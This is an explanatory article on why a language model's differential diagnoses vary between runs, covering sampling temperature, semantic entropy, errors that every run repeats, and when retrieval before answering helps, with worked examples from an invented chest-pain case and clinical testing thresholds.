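# When a language model's diagnoses disagree: missing evidence and the safety case for retrieval

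## How a language model produces a list of diagnoses, and what retrieval adds

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and both clinicians and patients ask them which conditions could explain a set of symptoms. Given the same patient description twice, word for word, a model may put a blood clot first one time and a heart attack first the next. The model may lack some piece of information, and it might do better if it could look things up before answering. Judging either idea requires knowing how clinicians list possible diagnoses and how a model generates such a list.

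### The differential diagnosis

In an invented case, a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness that began that morning. The pain is sharp and gets worse when she breathes in. Her pulse is fast and her blood oxygen is a little low. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

Many conditions can look like this. The review *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* groups them into ischemic heart disease (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), other cardiovascular diseases, and diseases of the lungs and other organs. Three are enough for this example: acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and closely related conditions; pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs; and pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The first two are easy to confuse.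 The case report *Concurrent Acute Coronary Syndrome and Pulmonary Embolism* notes that either can cause chest pain, breathlessness, changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG) and raised troponin.

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Clinicians sometimes treat the top entry as the working diagnosis, which the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Has sufficient information been collected?* describes as likely but unconfirmed. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how clinicians repeatedly gather information, interpret it and revise the list. They gather information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. Once one or two candidates remain, they check whether the leading one accounts for the signs and symptoms. They can start treatment before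 they are certain, as long as they are confident enough to choose the next step well. Ten minutes after the woman arrives, it is appropriate for the list to include three dangerous conditions.

### Sampling and temperature

A model builds its list out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt (the text it received) and whatever it has generated so far. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. That token joins the text, and the next step begins. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, trace run-to-run variation to this draw: the output can differ even when the model, the prompt and the settings stay the same. (A run is one answer generated from a given case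 and prompt.)

Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If z(v) is the score of token v, the probability of drawing it is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. A low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows it. At T = 0 the formula breaks down, and by convention the software simply takes the top-scoring token.

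Suppose the model is about to name the woman's leading diagnosis and, for simplicity, that each diagnosis is a single token. At T = 1 the probabilities are 55% for pulmonary embolism, 30% for acute coronary syndrome and 15% for pericarditis. The probability that two runs agree on the leading diagnosis is then 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15², or about 41%. At T = 0.5 the same scores give roughly 73%, 22% and 5%, and the chance of agreement rises to 58%. At T = 0 every run should lead with pulmonary embolism. The patient and the medical knowledge stored in the model are the same at all three settings, so a rate of disagreement means little unless the reader knows the value of T.

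Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured the effect of temperature on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it each of four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, and required exactly three diagnoses per answer. With examination findings included, the correct diagnosis came first in every run at temperature 0 and in 89.4% of runs at temperature 1. The average number of distinct diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to 26.25. That count is always at least three, and it pools 250 runs, so a diagnosis that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared every time. The study was small, with only four cases and one model, but its results changed in the direction the formula predicts.

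Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this explanation, which comes from the company Thinking Machines Lab. When two tokens are nearly tied in probability, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and all the text after it can change. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical ones after switching to software whose results do not depend on the batch.

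Users of recent models often cannot control the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes the default. Google ignores the setting in Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models, and a user's post in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Claude Opus 5 also generates reasoning before its answer unless the user turns this off. The model produces that text token by token too, so two runs can diverge long before either names a disease. Jarrett and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their figures may not apply to them.

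Random sampling produces little disagreement when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a linguistic study with no medical content, explains that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution the model already has. The model in that study gave highly stable answers at every temperature from 0 to 2. If the woman's model had put 99% on acute coronary syndrome when she actually had a clot in her lungs, nearly every run would have given the same wrong diagnosis, which is called a stable error.

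### A long list and a changing list

"The model gave several diagnoses" can describe two different situations. In the first, a single run lists pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome and pericarditis, and a hundred more runs give the same three in the same order. The list is long but the runs agree on it, and a careful doctor might write the same one. In the second, one run gives only pulmonary embolism and another gives only acute coronary syndrome, so a clinician who asked once would see only one of the two.

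Lists can agree on the leading diagnosis and differ on the rest. In the carbon monoxide case that Jarrett and colleagues used, the number of distinct diagnoses rose from 5 at temperature 0 to 25 at temperature 1, but carbon monoxide poisoning came first in all 1,250 lists, so all the variety was in second and third place. Anyone who measures disagreement therefore has to decide whether to compare leading diagnoses or whole lists, and list length also matters. Jarrett and colleagues capped theirs at three partly because a long, unranked list can score as accurate merely by including everything.

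Some apparent disagreement is only a difference in wording. In one study's main analysis, GPT-4o produced 371 different diagnosis names, which human reviewers merged into 91 categories. Merging takes clinical judgment. The reviewers treated "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" as the same diagnosis, although the second term is broader. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over distinct meanings, depends on a similar grouping step. Other differences come from software faults. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents (models that take actions such as placing orders) five times on each task. Some referrals went through on four runs but were lost on the fifth because the system could not read the agent's output.

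A hospital that looks only at average scores can miss how often a model changes its answer to the same case. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) asked four models the same cancer-drug questions three times each at temperature 1. The overall rate at which a model endorsed drugs in cases of known resistance changed by at most 4.8 percentage points between repeats. But on individual cases, all three answers agreed only 75.6% to 88.8% of the time, depending on the model.

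### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval means finding passages in an outside source and giving them to the model before it answers. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software or the model itself first draws a query from the case. Here, the query might be "sharp chest pain on breathing in, breathlessness, fast pulse, raised troponin."

Most of the text-based diagnostic systems that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Large language models for disease diagnosis* then search by comparing vectors, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software converts every source passage into a vector in advance, then converts the query in the same way and picks the passages with the closest vectors. Some systems instead match fixed text patterns or search a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts.

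For the woman, the search might return part of the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*. Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System* summarizes the guideline's testing rule. If clinicians put the probability of a clot below 50%, they order a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clot, and follow it with imaging if the result is high. If they think a clot is more likely than that, they go straight to imaging, normally a CT scan of the lung arteries. The guideline also sorts patients into five new severity categories. A model whose training ended before the guideline came out in February 2026 could not have learned these categories from it.

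The software adds the retrieved passages to the prompt beside the case, and the model samples its answer as before. The passages shift the probabilities, but two runs with identical passages can still differ because the answer is sampled. The passages can also make a wrong diagnosis more likely, so retrieval can lower accuracy as well as raise it. For example, a search based too heavily on the raised troponin may return only pages about heart attacks.

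The citation comes last and lets a reader check a claim against its source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. On its measure of verbatim quoting, GPT-5-mini scored between 97.7% and 99.7% over three rounds, while the older GPT-4.1-mini scored between 35.3% and 39.0%. An exact quotation shows what the source contains, but the passage may still not apply to this woman.

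### Case evidence and reference evidence

Suppose the woman had a knee operation three weeks ago, and the emergency note does not mention it. Recent surgery makes a clot more likely, and the guideline lists it as a predisposing factor. That general fact is reference evidence, which is medical knowledge of the kind found in guidelines, textbooks and research papers. Case evidence is information about this particular patient, which no guideline contains. It includes her operation, the rest of her history, her examination and her test results.

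Pericarditis shows the same split. Clinicians diagnose it when a patient has at least two of four findings. *Myopericarditis and Pulmonary Edema* lists these as typical sharp chest pain, a rubbing sound heard through the stethoscope, certain ECG changes, and fluid around the heart. The rule is reference evidence. The woman has the pain, but only an examination or a test can establish whether she has a second finding.

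Retrieval can supply medical knowledge or facts about the patient, depending on where the software searches. It can find the guideline in a library, or it might find the surgeon's discharge letter in the patient's own record. Library retrieval can still help indirectly when facts about the patient are missing, because a passage on risk factors may suggest a question about recent operations, but someone has to ask it. Jarrett and colleagues found that GPT-4o put cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, first in all 250 runs at temperature 0 when the examination findings were included. When they withheld those findings, which included jaundice and a tender upper abdomen, the model did not name cholangitis in any of 1,250 runs. Since the model made the diagnosis when it had the findings, it was missing facts about the patient rather than medical knowledge.

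### Scoring an uncertainty signal

Using disagreement between runs as a warning requires measuring how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. One common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

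Suppose a model answers five cases ten times each, and the signal is the number of runs that give the most common diagnosis. The counts are 10, 9 and 6 for the three cases it gets right, and 8 and 5 for the two it gets wrong. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong case, the right case has the higher count in five (the exception is 6 against 8), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we add a sixth case with a stable error, where all ten runs give the same wrong diagnosis, the AUROC drops to 5.5/9, or 0.61.

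Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives its leading diagnosis 80% confidence in each of 100 cases like the woman's, it is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of those diagnoses are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are. A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

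### Three claims

The case for looking things up whenever a model's diagnoses disagree rests on three claims, which people often run together:

1. Disagreement predicts error. When runs on a case name different diagnoses, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong than when they agree.
2. The error comes from missing evidence. The model went wrong because it lacked a fact about the patient or a piece of medical knowledge, and would have done better with it.
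3. Retrieval repairs more answers than it breaks. Across many cases, the wrong diagnoses that retrieved passages put right outnumber the right ones that they spoil.

The model's diagnoses for the woman might vary from run to run, and often be wrong, because it weighs her symptoms badly, even if the prompt contains every relevant fact. If a fact is missing, retrieval still might not supply it. For example, the missing fact might be her knee operation, while the software searches a library of guidelines, which would not include her medical history.

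## What disagreement between runs can and cannot reveal in theory

Testing any of these three claims requires a measure of how much a set of runs disagrees. A popular choice is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict which of a model's answers were wrong. But several causes can produce the same entropy.

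### Calculating semantic entropy

The calculation has three steps: run the model several times on the same prompt, put answers that share a meaning into one group, and measure how evenly the runs spread over the groups. If p(c) is the share of runs in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose ten runs on the woman with chest pain put pulmonary embolism first five times, pneumonia three times and pericarditis twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The same answers give 1.49 bits with base-2 logarithms and 0.45 with base 10, so copying a threshold from one paper to another requires checking the base. Ten identical answers give zero in any base, since the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Ten different answers give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten runs.

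Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Counting runs, as above, worked about as well and needs only the text of the answers. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1, which they graded for correctness. The AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, which included biomedical questions but no patient cases.

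With a sample as small as ten runs, the calculated entropy can be too low. Suppose that on each run a model has a 90% chance of naming pulmonary embolism and a 10% chance of naming pneumonia. The true entropy is 0.33 nats, but about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) all ten runs will name pulmonary embolism and the calculated entropy will be zero. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared small samples with sets of 100 runs and found that the usual calculation gives too low a value on average.

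Their correction adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n runs produce k meanings, and f of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is kn/(n − f). If seven of ten runs give pulmonary embolism and the other three give pneumonia, pericarditis and heart attack, the estimate is 4 × 10/7, or about 5.7, so one or two more diagnoses have probably yet to appear. If all ten answers are identical, no meaning appears only once, so the formula gives a total of 1 and the entropy stays at zero.

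### Deciding which diagnoses mean the same

Suppose that three of the five runs for pulmonary embolism use that name and the other two use "venous thromboembolism," an umbrella term for clots in the deep veins and clots in the lungs. If we group the two names, the entropy is still 1.03 nats. If we count them separately, the shares become 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy rises to 1.37. A system that retrieves whenever entropy exceeds 1.2 would retrieve only if the names were counted separately, even though the ten answers are the same in both cases.

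Farquhar and colleagues group two answers only if each implies the other, which they checked with GPT-3.5. Their rule separates "pulmonary embolism" from "venous thromboembolism", because a pulmonary embolism is always a venous thromboembolism but a venous thromboembolism may be in the leg. They report a similar failure with dates, in which some runs answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method treated the model as uncertain although the difference probably did not matter.

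*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, had GPT-5-mini group answers by their core clinical idea and ignore differences in level of detail. That instruction would probably put the two names in one group. The study argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. This seems fair when researchers rank hundreds of questions by entropy, since a few odd groupings will hardly change the ranking. It is less reassuring for a hospital that acts whenever one patient's entropy crosses a fixed threshold.

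Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, measured how much entropy depends on how diagnoses are grouped. They ran five models 500 times on each of two diagnosis questions and calculated entropy over both the exact names and broad clinical categories. After receiving answers to some clarifying questions, Mistral Large used three different names across runs for the condition of a patient with ischemic heart disease, for an entropy of 1.145 bits. All three names fell in the same category, so the category entropy was zero.

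Broad categories can also hide real disagreement. A category called "lung disease" would merge pulmonary embolism with pneumonia and cut the entropy of the woman's diagnoses from 1.03 to 0.50 nats. Doctors treat pulmonary embolism with blood thinners and most pneumonia with antibiotics, so they would want to know about that disagreement.

### From one diagnosis to a whole list

Semantic entropy is best suited to short answers that make one claim, but a differential diagnosis contains several. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, adapted the measure to lists. Their system interviews a simulated patient, generates five lists of diagnoses, pools all the entries, groups the synonyms and calculates the entropy of the pool. It then divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups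 to give a score between 0 and 1. Srivastava and colleagues interpret 0 as complete agreement, and their system flags any case above 0.5.

The formula does not distinguish between several diagnoses within one list and different diagnoses across runs. If all five runs list pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome and pericarditis, the pool holds 15 entries in three equal groups, and the score is 1, the highest possible, although the runs agree completely. If the runs keep the first two diagnoses but each gives a different third one, they disagree more, yet the score falls to 0.84 because the groups are no longer the same size.

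In the main test, on 150 cases, the average score was 0.93. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 85% of the cases must have been above the threshold, so the flag did little to single out the uncertain ones. Srivastava and colleagues also found slightly lower scores for patients with more complete histories (a correlation of −0.18), as we would expect if missing case evidence causes disagreement. But this correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and the score partly reflects the length of the lists.

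The full system was also more accurate than a simple baseline, at 49.3% against 38.0%, but this does not show that measuring entropy helped. The full system got credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in its five pooled lists, while the baseline had only one list. With the more thorough interview but only a single list, accuracy was 32.7%.

A simpler approach is to calculate entropy over only the first diagnosis in each list. Both invented sets of lists above would then score zero, since pulmonary embolism leads every list, but a dangerous condition could drop in and out of second place without affecting the score. Treating each complete list as a single answer has the opposite problem, because five lists that differ only in third place would count as five unrelated answers. A hospital that mainly worries about missed heart attacks might do better to track the share of runs that include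 a heart attack anywhere in the list.

### Why runs disagree

The woman's ten runs could split five, three and two for different reasons. The emergency note may leave out her knee operation, so the model lacks case evidence. Or the note may mention the operation, but the model lacks reference evidence, such as how long after surgery the risk of a clot lasts. Or nothing may have been left out, and her findings may fit several diseases, in which case a good doctor would also hesitate until the scan came back. Finally, all ten runs may have produced the same diagnosis, a clot in the lungs, but under three names that the grouping step fails to merge.

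Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response: asking the woman about recent operations, looking up a guideline, ordering a scan, or fixing the software. Entropy cannot distinguish these causes because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. Ten runs that split into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03 nats whatever the cause.

Missing case evidence and ambiguous findings are hard to separate, since a scan result is also a fact about the patient. The practical difference is whether the fact already exists somewhere, such as in the patient's memory or an old discharge letter.

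The four causes do not exhaust the list, since poor weighing of the facts or a higher temperature can also spread the answers.

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question itself, such as a vague description of symptoms, and epistemic when it comes from what the model has not learned. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula for separating them. Let x be the prompt, y the answer and θ the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Training data never fix these completely, so the formula averages over all the plausible values of θ:

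H(E_θ[p(y|x,θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y|x,θ))] + I(y; θ|x).

The left side is the entropy of the averaged answers. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average entropy of the answers from each version of the model. The last term, the epistemic part, measures how much the answer depends on which version we have.

Two equally plausible versions of a model can have the same total uncertainty for different reasons. If each version names pulmonary embolism half the time and acute coronary syndrome half the time, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. The total is also 0.69 nats if one version always names pulmonary embolism and the other always names acute coronary syndrome, but then it is all epistemic. A hospital has only one version, so in the second case its ten runs would all agree, and the uncertainty would show only if someone ran the other version.

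In real models the division is less clean, because a model that never learned a fact may guess differently on each run, and its ignorance then adds to the entropy within a single version. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that the distinction matters because an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or for handing the case to someone else. A single number that combines both kinds cannot identify which response is right.

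*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that removing details from a medical question does not reliably make a model's answers more varied. The researchers had a language model rewrite medical exam questions to make them vaguer, for example by removing clinical details. Semantic entropy barely distinguished the vague questions from the clear originals, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62 across four models and three sets of questions. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored at least 0.89 on the same task, though it may partly have learned to recognize the rewriter's style. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

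### Errors that every run repeats

Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

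Elsewhere the paper describes confabulations as errors "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge." That is close to the second of the three claims, but the main experiments did not test it, since they measured whether entropy predicts errors, not what causes them. It gets some support from the fact that the models made too few errors to study when given the background passages that came with some of the questions, so the researchers withheld those passages. But for at least one of the question sets, the passages contain the answer, whereas no guideline contains the woman's diagnosis.

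Missing evidence can also produce no disagreement. Abbasian and colleagues wrote questions that left out symptoms the patient could have reported. One patient had viral pharyngitis, a sore throat caused by a virus. Without the missing symptoms, several combinations of model and prompt gave acute tonsillitis on all 500 runs, so their entropy and accuracy were both zero. On the heart disease question, leaving out symptoms led to disagreement instead, and one model gave 17 different diagnoses. Two questions are far too few to establish how often each pattern occurs, but they show that both are possible with recent models.

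Semantic entropy cannot detect stable errors, which the model repeats in every run. A stable error has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can rank as more certain. At best, a correct answer ties with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If all errors were stable, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5, apart from sampling noise.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 answers to each of a set of trivia and science questions, and separated the errors a model repeated in all 15 from those that varied. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between answers, detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the repeated ones with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. In larger models the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly, so disagreement catches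 a smaller share of errors as models grow. The repeated errors tended to differ between models. When one model made such an error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Comparing two models might therefore expose some errors that repeated runs of one model cannot.

Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect to size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares answers with reasoning switched on and off in each of two sizes of the model Qwen3, so the parameters are identical. Reasoning reduced the number of errors on math, science and general exam questions, but the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Althoubi tested diagnoses. If the pattern holds there,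 current reasoning models should make fewer errors in hospitals, but disagreement between runs should reveal a smaller share of them.

### Reading the answers instead of counting them

The content of the answers provides more information than the size of the groups. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89, apparently in bits. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then read each question with its ten answers and labeled the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap, or both. When it found a knowledge gap, it also named the missing fact.

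One of their questions asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers gave Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, while others gave Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. Both are correct, and they differ because the question doesn't specify which part of 1920 it means. Another question asks how energy changes form in a flashlight. Half the answers treated the battery as a store of electrical energy rather than chemical energy, so here the model was missing a fact.

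To test the labels, Nan and colleagues rewrote the questions more clearly and measured how far the entropy fell. It should fall most where ambiguity was the cause, and it did, though by modest margins. With GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have several valid answers, entropy fell by 42% for questions labeled ambiguous and by 30% for those labeled knowledge gaps. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it fell by 28% and 24%. Nan and colleagues suggest that clarification also helps a model understand a question when the problem is missing knowledge. Many of the labels may also have been wrong.

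The second test used physics and chemistry questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro. Nan and colleagues assumed these were clear and skipped the labeling step. They searched the web for each missing fact and put a short passage about it in front of the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on the high-entropy questions rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 28% to 35% and from 31% to 36%. So retrieval can correct many answers when a model disagrees with itself, but how many depends heavily on the model. The test included only high-entropy questions, so it did not measure retrieval's effect on the others.

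The researchers then inspected 40 of the high-entropy questions by hand. The model got 23 of them wrong even with the added passage, mostly because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. In those cases, a missing fact was at most part of the problem.

Nan and colleagues had no answer key for the causes of disagreement, so they could not measure how often the labels were right. None of their questions came from a medical set. With real patients, stable errors would never reach the second model, because their entropy is too low to pass the threshold. The pattern of answers can also point only to facts that at least some of the answers touch on. If none of the woman's ten runs mentions surgery, comparing them will not reveal that the note left out her operation, though the second model might ask about it anyway.

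### When triggered retrieval beats the alternatives

Triggered retrieval competes with two simpler policies, which are to retrieve for every case and to retrieve for none. Call a case flagged if the disagreement between its runs passes the threshold. Let R be the number of wrong answers that retrieval would repair and B the number of right answers that it would break, counted separately for the flagged cases and the rest. Compared with never retrieving, the change in correct answers is

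triggered: R(flagged) − B(flagged)

always: R(flagged) − B(flagged) + R(rest) − B(rest).

Triggered retrieval beats never retrieving when R(flagged) is greater than B(flagged). It beats always retrieving when B(rest) is greater than R(rest), because retrieving for the rest would then cause a net loss. It is the best of the three only when both conditions hold.

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 cases and flags 300. The table shows invented results for the flagged cases and two possibilities for the other 700.

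| Cases | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 flagged | 60 | 15 | +45 |
| 700 others, few stable errors | 14 | 28 | −14 |
| 700 others, many stable errors | 70 | 28 | +42 |

When there are few stable errors, triggered retrieval gains 45 correct answers and always retrieving gains 31. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026), a study of mental-health questions, found a comparable pattern on questions meant to provoke unsafe responses. Retrieving every time raised the failure rate, while retrieving for 7.5% of the questions did not.

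With many stable errors, triggered retrieval still gains 45, but always retrieving gains 87. The extra repairs come from cases where every run gave the same wrong diagnosis, so there was no disagreement to trigger retrieval. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a similar result on a set of difficult medical questions, where always retrieving beat every selective strategy.

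We can also write the condition in terms of error rates. Let e be the share of answers in a group that are wrong, r the chance that retrieval repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Retrieval helps the group on balance when er > (1 − e)b, or equivalently, e > b/(r + b).

Suppose half of the 300 flagged answers are wrong, and retrieval repairs 40% of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the right ones. That gives the 60 repaired and 15 broken answers in the table. Retrieval would help this group on balance at any error rate above 20%, and the group's rate is 50%. Among the other 700, suppose 70 answers are wrong, and retrieval repairs 20% of the wrong ones and breaks about 4.4% of the right ones. The break-even error rate is about 18% and the actual rate is 10%, so retrieval does harm on balance. In the version with many stable errors, suppose 140 of the 700 are wrong,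 and retrieval repairs half of those and breaks 5% of the right answers. The break-even rate is 9% and the actual rate is 20%, so the hospital should retrieve for these cases too.

In both versions disagreement predicts error, because flagged answers are wrong 50% of the time and the others 10% or 20%. The first of the three claims can therefore be true even when triggered retrieval is the wrong policy. The trigger needs to predict whether retrieval will help, which may be harder than predicting error. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) tested how well a model's own confidence, rather than disagreement between runs, predicts a benefit from retrieval. The AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.63 for models from three companies.

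These counts weight all errors equally. If a broken answer does w times as much harm as a repaired one prevents, the first condition becomes R(flagged) > w × B(flagged). With 60 repaired and 15 broken, triggered retrieval stops being worthwhile once w reaches 4. That could happen if the broken answers were mostly missed clots and the repaired ones mostly minor illnesses. The trigger also takes time, because the hospital has to run the model repeatedly on all 1,000 cases to find the 300 to flag. Liu and colleagues measured 10 to 26 seconds per question for semantic entropy, against about one second for a single answer, so retrieving for every case could be faster.

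Any study that applies these conditions has to count both the wrong answers that retrieval corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a system that chose when to retrieve solved 25 math problems that the same model had missed without retrieval, but got 25 others wrong that the model had solved.

Chance alone can produce numbers like these. Suppose pulmonary embolism is the woman's correct diagnosis and half of all runs put it first. If a researcher runs the model a second time without retrieval, the answer will change from wrong to right 25% of the time and from right to wrong 25% of the time. These changes are most common in flagged cases because those are the cases where the runs disagree. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the most common diagnosis over many runs before and after retrieval, or by rerunning the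 flagged cases without retrieval as a control.

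## What clinicians do when possible diagnoses conflict

Clinicians tend to gather more information when they are torn between diagnoses, which is similar to using retrieval when a model's runs disagree. But clinicians do not investigate every doubt, and when they do investigate, searching the medical literature is only one of their options. Clinicians can also disagree for different reasons than a model's runs do.

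### When a test is worth doing

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should test for a disease, treat it or do neither, based on how likely the patient is to have it. Below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

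Both thresholds build on a simpler one, which is the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good if no test is available. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treating is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H/(H + B).

A test brings in two more numbers. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of people without the disease who test negative. For a test with no cost or risk of its own, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give these formulas:

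testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

Suppose that treating a patient who has a clot in the lungs does nine times as much good as treating a patient without one does harm, and that a test for clots has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Without the test, a doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. If the test is available, the testing threshold is 1.2% and the test-treatment threshold is 50%. The table shows how the test result would change the probability of a clot in three patients.

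| Before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 8% | Neither test nor treat |
| 30% | 5% | 79% | Test |
| 60% | 14% | 93% | Treat |

The test result could change the doctor's decision only for the patient at 30%. Even a positive result leaves the patient at 1% below the 10% probability above which the doctor would treat, and even a negative result leaves the patient at 60% above it.

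Emergency doctors have published testing thresholds to use for the woman with chest pain. Using Pauker and Kassirer's method, *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) put the threshold for pulmonary embolism at 1.8%. Below that, as the trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* explains, doctors would have to follow a positive D-dimer with a CT scan that does more harm than good. The 2004 study also produced an eight-item checklist for identifying patients who need no test. The woman, who is 54, fails it on age alone because it requires patients to be under 50. For acute coronary syndrome, *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* calculated a similar testing threshold of 2.0%. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* found that when a clot is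 very likely to begin with, a negative CT scan is not enough to rule it out, even with a negative D-dimer.

Clinicians often use treatment thresholds far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for tuberculosis of the lungs was about 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors mind a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012) includes such feelings in the formula, so a doctor who feels the harms of treatment more strongly than its benefits needs a higher probability before treating. Doctors who agree on how likely a disease is may therefore disagree about whether to treat it.

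The break-even error rate for retrieval, b/(r + b), has the same form as the treatment threshold. Retrieval corresponds to treatment, and a wrong answer corresponds to disease. A right answer that retrieval turns into a wrong one corresponds to a healthy person harmed by needless treatment.

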